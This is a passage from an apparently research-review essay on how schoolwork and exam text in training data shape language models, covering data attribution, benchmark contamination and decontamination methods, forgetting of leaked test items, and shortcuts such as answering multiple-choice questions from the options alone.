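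The GRASP results also show why adding up scores for single documents can mislead. A thousand copies of the same exercise might each have a high score, but the model gains little from the last 900. Min and colleagues trained models on different subsets of the data and compared the actual results with their predictions. When they predicted results by adding the documents' scores, the average rank correlation over five benchmarks was 0.09. Accounting for overlap between documents raised it to 0.36. Simple sums should therefore do badly on study sites with many near-identical questions.

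### Tracing fine-tuning data for maths and code

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so researchers can score every example. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with the same formula in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, using the average log-probability of 100 correct answers as *f*.

In one study, researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100,000 maths examples and 75,000 programming examples. Harder problems derived from MATH had more influence than easier ones, both on GSM8K and on a set of Python tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Hard maths problems were again more useful than easy ones, but easy programming tasks helped programming more than hard ones did.

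To test the effect of difficulty, Kou and colleagues replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers out of 30. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 20% to 23%. On the 2025 competition, that model improved from 13.3% to 23.3%, but the opposite replacement improved it by the same amount. The effect of difficulty is therefore much less certain than the doubled 2024 score suggests.

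The study also scored individual passages within solutions. Passages that tried another approach after reaching the right answer had a positive influence on both maths and programming. Removing them from the training data lowered accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 77.2% to 73.8%. Polished homework solutions rarely include such passages.

If the same pattern held in pretraining, routine worksheets would help less than competition problems with long solutions. But Kou and colleagues started from models that had already finished pretraining and could do basic arithmetic. Easy exercises might help a model much more while it is still learning arithmetic.

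### Searching open training data

The developers of OLMo publish its training data, so researchers can search it for the wording of a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each.

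In one example, OLMo 2 correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME. In one step, the model calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found that step verbatim in the data used after pretraining. Any textbook on the subject might contain the same calculation, so the model could well have written it without that document. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer.

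Exact matching is also poorly suited to worked solutions. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, so the tool can't match a solution of several lines as a whole. Different numbers also break matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code, where OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens once the names in a program had changed. If a model learned a method from the invented train problem and applied it to a car, its answer would have few long matches with the page, even though the model had learned what the page was meant to teach.

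*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares a model's answers with its training data by internal activity instead of wording. The study gave Olmo-3-7B problems from MATH and started its answers with 20 different phrases. The phrases that improved accuracy most made the model's activity while answering more similar to its activity on step-by-step solutions from midtraining. Similarity to pretraining text did not noticeably increase for any source.

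The researchers then replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the midtraining data and trained the model on 10 billion tokens of it. The nonsense phrase became about as effective a cue as the original. For this model, midtraining seems to have set what triggers a step-by-step answer. But the study measured only changes caused by the opening phrase, so web pages could still have taught the model the maths it used with or without such a phrase.

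### From procedures to homework solutions

Homework text may help models learn methods. Models seem to learn methods from documents that demonstrate them, as worked solutions do, and at least one page of worked solutions was highly influential. But Ruis and colleagues tested only three simple tasks, all taught at school. Pages that demonstrate two-step arithmetic are likely to be school pages, whereas methods for programming or legal analysis have many other sources. Even for calculating slopes, over a third of the documents that contained a method were code.

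Models can also pick up useful procedures from text with no connection to school. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model needed 14% less text to learn from a set of maths problems when it was first trained on a small amount of abstract, rule-generated data. A worked solution may help because it shows a sequence of operations, in which case other text could replace it.

The sample of 2.5 billion tokens may also have been too small to capture rare documents with a much larger influence, such as pages that contain the exact questions. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such basic maths, since the documents they found were relevant and had similar effects on related questions. Their argument is reasonable for small sums, but less so for an unusual exam question that appears on only a few pages.

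A document can also make an answer more likely without making it more accurate. Suppose the model's solution to the train problem has 40 tokens, two of which form the number 72. If a page raises the log-probability of each of the other 38 tokens by 0.01 and lowers that of each number token by 0.05, its total influence is 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28. This total is positive even though the page makes the correct number less likely. Scoring only the tokens of the final result, and comparing them with those of a plausible wrong result, would avoid this problem.

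A page's influence on one model does little to predict its influence on another. Ruis and colleagues gave the same 36 questions to both Command R models, which had trained on the same data. The correlation between the two models' document influence scores averaged 0.02, and the highest for any question was 0.19.

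## Exam questions that are both training text and test items

Attribution on a small sample of a corpus can easily miss the few pages that contain a test question word for word. Benchmarks made from exams are especially prone to having their questions in the training data, because those questions were usually on study sites before the benchmark was made. Training on test questions many times, or late in a run, can raise scores by more than 10 percentage points. But the effect of a few copies early in training mostly fades. Models score about the same on newly written exams as on older ones, or several points lower.

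### MMLU and the pages it came from

Contamination usually starts when a benchmark is released and copies of it spread across the web. MMLU's questions were already online before its release, because students collected them from practice material for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A crawl can therefore pick up an MMLU question from the site that first published it, and that page will remain in the training data even if a developer deletes every copy of the benchmark file.

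Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020. For each of the 57 subjects, they compared the model's accuracy with the average log-probability it gave to the text of the questions. A model can easily predict a question it has memorised, so widespread memorisation should have produced high accuracy in the subjects with the most predictable questions. Instead, the correlation was −0.43 when the prompt had no solved examples and −0.56 when it had some. They concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions.

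That check could have missed a moderate amount of memorisation. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, so five memorised ones would barely change a subject's averages. Differences between subjects could also produce a negative correlation by themselves. For example, arithmetic questions may have predictable wording but still have been hard for GPT-3.

Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that most of their questions came from PDFs or websites with the questions and answers on separate pages. This gives some protection, because a model learns very little from an answer key that reads "17. C" without question 17. The protection disappears once another site prints the two together, and solution sites have good reason to do so because students search for past questions to find the answers.

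Godey and colleagues found that IndiaBIX, a site of practice questions, has a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. Its pages are in the DCLM corpus, which supplied much of the training data for OLMo 2. The students who compiled MMLU may have taken the questions from IndiaBIX, or the site may have copied them from the same exam the students used. Either way, OLMo 2's training data included the questions next to their answers.

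Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if excerpts from the top five results contained the exact text of the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This rule flagged 13.8% of the questions, including four of the nine on electrical engineering. It can flag a question wrongly when a short answer such as "4" appears by chance, and it can miss one when the answer lies outside the excerpts. They searched a web index rather than a training corpus, so the result shows only that many questions and answers now appear together online.

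The paper's much higher figure, that six models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions on average, is less convincing. A model could show these signs by supplying one missing word from a question or half the words of a hidden wrong option, which someone who knew the subject could often do without having seen the question.

### What n-gram matching misses

Developers mostly find test questions in training data by matching n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. If a training document shares an n-gram with a test question, they remove the document. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and scalability.

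Here is an invented test question with 21 words:

```
Maya buys 4 notebooks at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20 dollar note.
How much change does she get?
```

It contains nine runs of 13 words, a common length for such filters since GPT-3. Now suppose that a worksheet in the training data has this version, followed by the solution 50 − 6 × 5 = 20:

```
Omar buys 6 notebooks at 5 dollars each and pays with a 50 dollar note.
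How much change does he get?
```

The worksheet and the test question share at most six consecutive words, "dollars each and pays with a", so a 13-word filter keeps the worksheet, and so would a seven-word filter. Changing only the 20 to a 50 would have got the worksheet past the 13-word filter, because all nine 13-word runs include that number. A model that learns from the worksheet still practises the exact calculation that the test question requires.

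Shorter runs catch more rewritten questions but also remove pages that don't contain the test question. "Dollar note how much change does" could easily appear on hundreds of unrelated worksheets. Exams are full of stock wording, which causes false matches even with long runs. The filter in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, looks for runs of 13 and 7 words but exempts a list of common 13-word phrases. Several are answer formats from exams, such as options that read "I only", "II only" and "III only". A six-word flashcard contains no 13-word run, so a developer needs another rule to find questions that short.

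Comparing embeddings is better at catching reworded questions, but according to the survey, it takes too much compute to use on very large corpora.

### The two phases of the Olmo 3 tool

*Olmo 3* comes with a decontamination tool called decon, which searches in two phases to save time. In the detection phase, it takes n-grams from a document at regular intervals and checks whether each occurs in a benchmark. Most documents have no match, and the tool moves on to the next one.

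When the tool finds a match, it starts the second phase, cluster expansion. It checks the n-grams on either side and counts how many also appear in the benchmark. If the count passes a threshold, the tool removes the document. If a page copied the Maya question exactly, the matches would continue across the whole question, but they would soon stop if the page shared only a stock phrase.

An early version of the tool failed on benchmarks made of short questions about a passage. The developers changed it to compare questions, answers and passages separately. It relies mainly on the question and uses the other parts as supporting evidence when the question is short. For multiple-choice tests, it matches the full text of the answer because the letters A to D are too common to identify a match.

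The developers used the tool mainly on data for midtraining and the stage after it, which extends how much text the model can process at once. They cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Exam questions could therefore remain in the much larger web corpus from the first stage.

The developers found much of the contamination in ready-made datasets, including Flan, a collection of benchmark items rewritten as instructions. Some sources contained entire test or validation sets. To measure the effect, the developers trained one model on 100 billion tokens of cleaned data and another on the same mix without cleaning. Cleaning lowered scores substantially on several benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Scores may have fallen partly because the tool also removed the benchmarks' training examples, which are legitimate practice material, including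 over 60,000 for DROP.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher, even though the uncleaned data contained the whole benchmark. Marin, another open model, had shown the same pattern, which its developers attributed to a mismatch in format between the leaked problems and the test prompt. Finding a benchmark in a corpus therefore doesn't establish that the leak raised the score.

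*FLUX* (2026) reports that decon flagged 243 of about 62 million ordinary web documents, or about four in a million. MMLU accounted for 117 of these documents and 322 test items, nearly three per document. That ratio would make sense if many of the pages were practice sets. If the 322 items are all different, they make up about 2% of MMLU, found in a sample of only 60 billion tokens.

### Overlaps in corpora and in models' output

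Older estimates of leakage vary widely. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found 1% to 45%, depending on the question-answering benchmark. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data, as described in the section on quality filters, but some of these are false positives. They searched for each question without its answer, so a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" counts as a match wherever it appears. They also missed questions that a website had formatted differently.

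Godey and colleagues then compared scores on the matched and unmatched questions. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched ones. The other nine models they tested also scored higher on those questions, by 3.8 to 8.5 points, despite having trained on different data. The matched questions may simply be easier, or the same study sites may be in every model's training data. Godey and colleagues caution against treating the gap as proof of memorisation.

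The newest figures come from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which gave four base models a prompt with solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A base model will often invent another question in the same style, but sometimes these models wrote out other items from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, all the options or context, and the answer matched the original, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

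The table shows the percentage that leaked this way for seven of the 20 benchmarks they used. AGIEval consists of questions from admission and qualification exams, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| ARC, harder questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
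| AGIEval, English | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

Baidu's ERNIE model clearly trained on test items, but it is less likely that they came from study sites. The three tests in the table that leaked most, GSM8K, OpenBookQA and GPQA, contain questions written for the benchmark, while those taken from real exams leaked much less. After one MMLU algebra question, the model also wrote the next three in the order of the test file. The simplest explanation is that it trained on a copy of the benchmark itself. However, study sites often change the wording or the order of the options, so the strict matching rule may miss some leakage from them.

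The researchers also recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and its GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only the 19.9% of GSM8K problems that had not leaked could count toward the recalculated score, so it does not estimate what the model could do without leakage. The model solved about 86% of the unleaked problems and about 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, it solved 97% of the unleaked problems and 99% of the leaked ones.

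These gaps of about six and two points are much smaller than the recalculated scores suggest. They could understate the effect if the model had also memorised items that it did not write out. But they suggest that a model can recite most of a test and still solve problems of that kind.

### The same problem in different words

Exact matching misses semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The Omar problem would qualify, but their benchmarks consist of programming tasks and puzzles, not school exams.

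Researchers made embeddings of all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each programming problem, they took the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each one duplicated the problem. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

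Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds because the judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate in a check of 190 pairs. False positives could make the figures too high. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false duplicate among 100 matches. A second check by a stronger model should have removed many of these errors, and the MBPP result is less vulnerable to them because about 40% of its close matches were duplicates.

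Standard decontamination removed few of the duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5%. The Olmo 3 tool removed 5.8% for CodeForces and 0.1% for MBPP. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

To test whether these duplicates matter, the researchers first estimated a realistic rate. The MBPP matches they sampled were the closest 0.1% of the training data, and 40% of those were duplicates, so each test item has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples (0.001 × 0.4). They applied this rate to MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, because they had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They wrote four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items and included these 500 examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000.

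After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 MuSR items than models trained on a clean set, so the extra points came from practice with the type of problem. The evidence is weaker for the Olmo model than for the two Qwen models. Olmo showed no benefit after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the Olmo model trained on the clean set got worse.

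The duplication rate is realistic for one item, but the copies of all 125 items together made up 5% of the training set. The rate also applies to fine-tuning, and the same few examples might have much less effect when scattered through trillions of tokens.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because they mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the related benchmark was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance before and after, so it could hardly have shown a broader improvement. In a separate experiment on MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied items and 2 points on the others. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 9 points on the duplicated items and 7 points on the others. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have improved at programming in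 general and not just on the test it was trained on.

School maths probably has even more semantic duplicates than programming does, since thousands of worksheets repeat the same few kinds of problem. Removing them all would remove most of the arithmetic practice on the web. Whether such material counts as contamination or as training on the test task, a distinction covered in the section on training experiments, depends on what the score is for. A model that learned to calculate change from a problem about Omar can calculate change, but its success on a matching problem about Maya is poor evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar one.

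### Training on the test sets on purpose

In an extreme case, Godey and colleagues continued training their nearly finished Gaperon models on a mix that included the test sets of common benchmarks, with the multiple-choice options shuffled in some copies. They named the resulting models Garlic.

Test items had to make up 16% of the mix in the final training stage before the 8-billion-parameter model's average score reached that of Qwen2-7B, an ordinary model of about the same size. That is 16 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens. At higher shares, training repeated the test sets hundreds of times. Above 75%, the model memorised them, and its scores collapsed if a prompt differed even slightly from the format in training.

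MMLU accuracy rose from 52.0% to 64.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 52.2% to 79.8% for the 24-billion-parameter model. Even after seeing the tests repeatedly in training, the smaller model got over a third of the questions wrong. Godey and colleagues think the ordinary text in its training data kept it from memorising the tests completely.

Scores also rose on some tests that were not in the mix. Accuracy on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to 55.2% when test items made up 8% of the mix, and to 56.3% at 16%. The contaminated data included MMLU, which has several medical subjects, so the model may have learned relevant facts as well as practiced the question format. Scores on three other unseen tests changed little, but the CareQA result shows that a good score on a new benchmark doesn't rule out that a developer trained on an old one.

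The model got worse at continuing short children's stories. A language model rated its continuations about half a point lower than an earlier version's on each of coherence, style and originality, and about the same on grammar. The earlier version had not been trained on the test questions or on 400 billion tokens of other data, so the test questions may not explain the whole decline.

Ordinary web crawls contain a far smaller share of test items than this experiment used. The experiment is more useful as a measure of what a developer could gain by cheating, and as a warning about that incentive. Godey and colleagues also chose not to remove test items from the training data for their ordinary models, because they would be comparing those models with others whose developers might not have removed them.

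### Completing a problem from its first half

Without access to a model's training data, researchers can still test whether it has memorised a problem by giving it part of the problem and checking whether it writes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems from MATH.

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right final answer for 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given only the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the general Qwen2.5-7B model restored the original question, which asks how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and then solved it.

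On LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems released after the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered 2% of them. Its completion rate also dropped on newer problems from AIME, the American competition, from 20% for 2024 to zero for 2025, though each year has only 30 problems.

Completion rates depend on how much of the problem the model sees. When Wu and colleagues gave it 80% of the text, it completed 17% of the 2025 AIME problems too, presumably because the last few words of a maths problem are often easy to guess. The results with 40% or 60% of the text are better evidence of memorisation. The age of a problem set alone doesn't explain memorisation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of Minerva Math, a set from 2022.

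*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the test on more Qwen2.5 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. It found no consistent advantage for Qwen outside the older maths sets, which also suggests contamination.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on web pages that show the problems with full solutions, because the models' answers to truncated questions contained coherent reasoning. The researchers mention GitHub repositories as one source. Study sites could be another, since many competition problems were online long before the MATH benchmark existed.

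Researchers generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps as a test that no model could have memorised. With Qwen's usual chat format, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased. This doesn't show how much of Qwen's MATH-500 score comes from memory, because long calculations with awkward decimals need different skills from competition maths.

Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 even when they rewarded its answers at random. But on the newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had made the model better at retrieving answers it had memorised.

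### How much models forget

If a test question appears early in a model's training, the model may no longer benefit from it by the end. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured this by putting questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, into FineWeb-Edu text. They repeated each question 4 to 144 times and kept another 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison.

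Including test questions in the training text raised scores substantially when the amount of training was modest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio named after the Chinchilla model, correctly answered 52% of the questions that were not in its training text, 68% of those that appeared four times and 95% of those that appeared 144 times.

Longer training reduced the effect of repeated questions on accuracy. For a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, 12 copies of each question made no detectable difference. In another run, the researchers put all the copies early in training. After further training on clean text equal to five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, even 144 copies no longer raised accuracy.

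They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by adding test questions four times partway through its training. Accuracy on those questions rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the increase was gone, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate at step *j* is *η*ⱼ and the decay setting is *λ*, the share of an update from step *i* that survives to the last step *T* is

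(1 − *λη*ᵢ₊₁) × (1 − *λη*ᵢ₊₂) × … × (1 − *λη*_T)

With a weight decay of *λ* = 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, each step keeps 99.997% of the weights' previous values. After 100,000 steps, only about 5% of an update is left. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget even faster than this, because new text also overwrites what they learned. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, so the model loses very little of what it learns then. This supports the Olmo 3 developers' decision to concentrate on midtraining.

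Popular exam questions may be the worst case, because many sites copy them and the copies turn up throughout training. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) tested this pattern by retraining a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with test questions spread evenly through 210 billion tokens. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Larger models tend to remember more from the same number of copies, so the effect could be greater in today's biggest models.

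### Scores on newly written exams

The most practical check is to test a model on exams written after its training, because it can't have trained on those questions. However, one year's exam may be harder than another's, which makes scores hard to compare.

In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), five models that can process images as well as text all scored lower on school exam papers from March 2026 than on papers from around June 2025. The differences ranged from 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers matched the two sets by subject and use of images, and attribute the gap to contamination. However, the March and June papers could still differ in difficulty, and with only 358 questions in the older set, a 3-point gap could partly be due to chance.

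*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), a study of Vietnam's national exams, accounts for changes in exam difficulty by comparing the change in models' results with the change in students' results. If models had memorised the 2025 exams, their results should have fallen relative to students' on the 2026 exams. Across ten subjects, any such relative change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers call this a null result and don't claim that it proves the absence of contamination.

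There is also little sign that models do worse on newer professional exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on the most recent medical and dental exams. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), accuracy on Taiwanese legal exams was nearly flat from 2020 to 2024. This is weak evidence about newer models such as GPT-5, which could have trained on exams from all five years. GPT-4o, which probably finished training before the 2024 questions came out, scored 67.1% on the 2023 exam and 66.1% on the 2024 exam.

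Scores can be flat even when the old questions were in the training data. A model that can already solve most of an exam gains little from having memorized it, and one that was trained on a question only a few times may have forgotten it.

Other researchers try to prevent the problem rather than measure it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) tested models on South Korea's university entrance exam immediately after its release. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which introduces two benchmarks from Greek exams, argues that models are unlikely to have memorised question-answer pairs from the original PDFs and Word files. Like the similar argument about MMLU's separate answer pages, this is weaker if a study site reprints the questions with solutions. As a precaution, the researchers left the 2026 exam papers out of the public version of one of the benchmarks.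 This keeps the papers out of copies of the benchmark but doesn't remove any that are already online.

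## Answer style and reasoning shortcuts in tested models

Some models behave much as one would expect after heavy training on schoolwork. Certain base models write out a full solution when given only a maths question, many models can often pick the right multiple-choice option without seeing the question, and some calculate an answer to a problem that has none. There is little evidence that web pages cause this. When researchers compared versions of the same model, they often found that later training had changed the behaviour a lot. Some of the apparent shortcuts also come from flaws in the tests.

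### Worked solutions from base models

After a maths question, a base model might write a solution, but it might also write more questions or a sign-up notice. Chatbot developers avoid this with a template, which is fixed text around the user's question that marks where the question ends and the answer should start.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set. They posed each question once without a template and once in each of two templates, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model had answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question posed without a template. Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with a template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one.

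Qwen2.5's maths models were also more accurate without a template. The table shows their average accuracy in percent over five maths benchmarks.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Question in Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Question in DeepSeek-R1's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

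Qwen's developers had included question-answer pairs from their chat data in pretraining. Liu and colleagues guess that they joined each question *q* to its answer *a* as one continuous text. Training on such text raises

log *p*(*q*, *a*) = log *p*(*q*) + log *p*(*a* | *q*)

so the model learns that a solution comes straight after a question, with no wrapper in between. If the guess is right, the style comes from pairs that the developers prepared and not from study pages in a crawl. The other models fit this explanation. They had presumably trained on plenty of study pages too, and they still needed a template. But Qwen's corpus may simply have contained more of those pages, and the experiment can't rule that out.

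Memorising test items could also raise scores when the prompt is only the question, since that looks most like the original source, but it can't explain the whole gain. On Minerva Math, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with four solved examples and 21.3% with the question alone, yet it completed only 0.4% of that benchmark's problems in the completion test described in the previous section.

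Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote solutions with asides such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", though only when prompted with a template. The asides became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, but they did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit that pretraining had already produced. That habit is more likely to have come from forum threads than from polished homework solutions, which rarely show a change of mind.

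Reproducing the layout of a particular site would be stronger evidence of where a model learned its answer style. Many answers on Brainly have the heading "Step-by-step explanation", so a base model that often wrote this exact heading after a bare question would probably have learned it there or from copies. The phrase "step by step" is much weaker evidence, because it is common in instruction data and prompts, and because midtraining alone can make it a cue for reasoning, as the Olmo 3 experiment with "duck duck goose" showed. The template experiment doesn't show whether models reproduce site layouts, since the judge recorded only whether the model answered. Sorting the other responses into new questions, menus and sign-up notices would show how much page layout the models had picked up.

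The source of a chatbot's essay style is even harder to trace. The structure of an introduction, three paragraphs and a conclusion could come from collections of sample essays, but human raters may also reward it in later training. Comparing a chatbot's essays with students' essays can show how they differ, but not why. A useful comparison would also include essays on the same prompts from the chatbot's base model.

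### Answering from the options alone

Researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only the answer options from a multiple-choice question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was the correct answer to the missing question, which asked which option would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

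The example comes from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025). The method comes from *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), which tested four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples with the questions removed, followed by only the answer options for a new item. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than always choosing the most common answer letter would give. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is unusually easy to exploit because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in writing style can reveal the answer.

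The 2024 study then tested how the models did it. Memory of the answer letters was not enough, because models given the question without informative options did no better than the baseline, with one slight exception. The study next showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. A model that accepted *k* options including the right one scored 1/*k*, the chance of guessing correctly among them. It scored 0 if it rejected the right one and 0.25 if it rejected everything. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the scores with all four options together, so the models must have been comparing options as well as judging each one alone.

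A model may also work out the missing question from the options. The researchers had Llama 2 write a question to fit the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC items on which it chose the right option and had written a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the original. Reconstructing a question takes knowledge of the subject, so this shortcut is much less worrying than choosing the odd one out.

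Newer models more often pick the right answer without seeing the question. The 2025 study tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The researchers classified the strategies in 180 written explanations of ARC answers. When a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where it chose the right option and 9% where it chose a wrong one. Explanations that relied on a shallow cue, such as one number looking "messier" than the others, had about half the odds of reaching the right answer.

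An explanation may not describe how the model chose its answer. The explanations in this study passed some basic checks, but several strategies could often lead to the same choice. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a tool for finding flawed questions, uses a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it inferred that the question is about recycling.

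On ARC and MMLU, models did far better with the full item than without the question, so a high score without the question doesn't mean that a model ignores it when it's there. The exception was SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly the same on it with and without the question when they answered directly, but the gap widened when they reasoned first.

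A model can pick up useful cues for answering multiple-choice questions from text other than exam pages, though exam pages could also teach it how test writers choose their options. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested a rule that uses no exam pages. For each item, they searched a corpus for passages related to the options, without using the question, and matched each passage to the option closest in meaning. The rule then picks the option with the most passages. With Wikipedia as the corpus, it scored up to 9.0% above random guessing on factual science questions. Right answers tend to appear more often in ordinary text than wrong ones. The study also found that terms common in a corpus are not necessarily the ones people recognise most easily.

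Some questions can be answered almost without a rule. One in the study, from the SciQ benchmark, asks which type of tree is dominant in temperate forests, and deciduous is the only option that is a type of tree. The other options are fungus, vines and shrubs.

Models can use the shortcut without instruction training. Microsoft released Phi-2, one of the four models in the 2024 study, without any. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark failed to beat the baseline, so Phi-2 must have beaten it on at least two of the three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to add much to the shortcut. Balepur and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the answers alone and rewarded others for reasoning that reached the right answer. The rewards improved scores on full questions more, but made little difference when the question was missing.

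The prompt matters somewhat more. The 2025 study instructed models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, GPT-5 Mini's options-only score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 49.4% when it reasoned first. The researchers' preliminary analysis attributed such drops mainly to models declining to answer. The design of the questions is therefore the best-supported explanation for models' ability to answer from the options alone. Web text supplies the knowledge the models exploit, but there is no particular sign that it has to be exam text.

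### The captain's age

Schoolchildren also take shortcuts. In a French study from 1980, first- and second-graders heard about a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and had to say how old the captain was. Most of them (78%) calculated an answer from the two numbers, typically 26 + 10 = 36.

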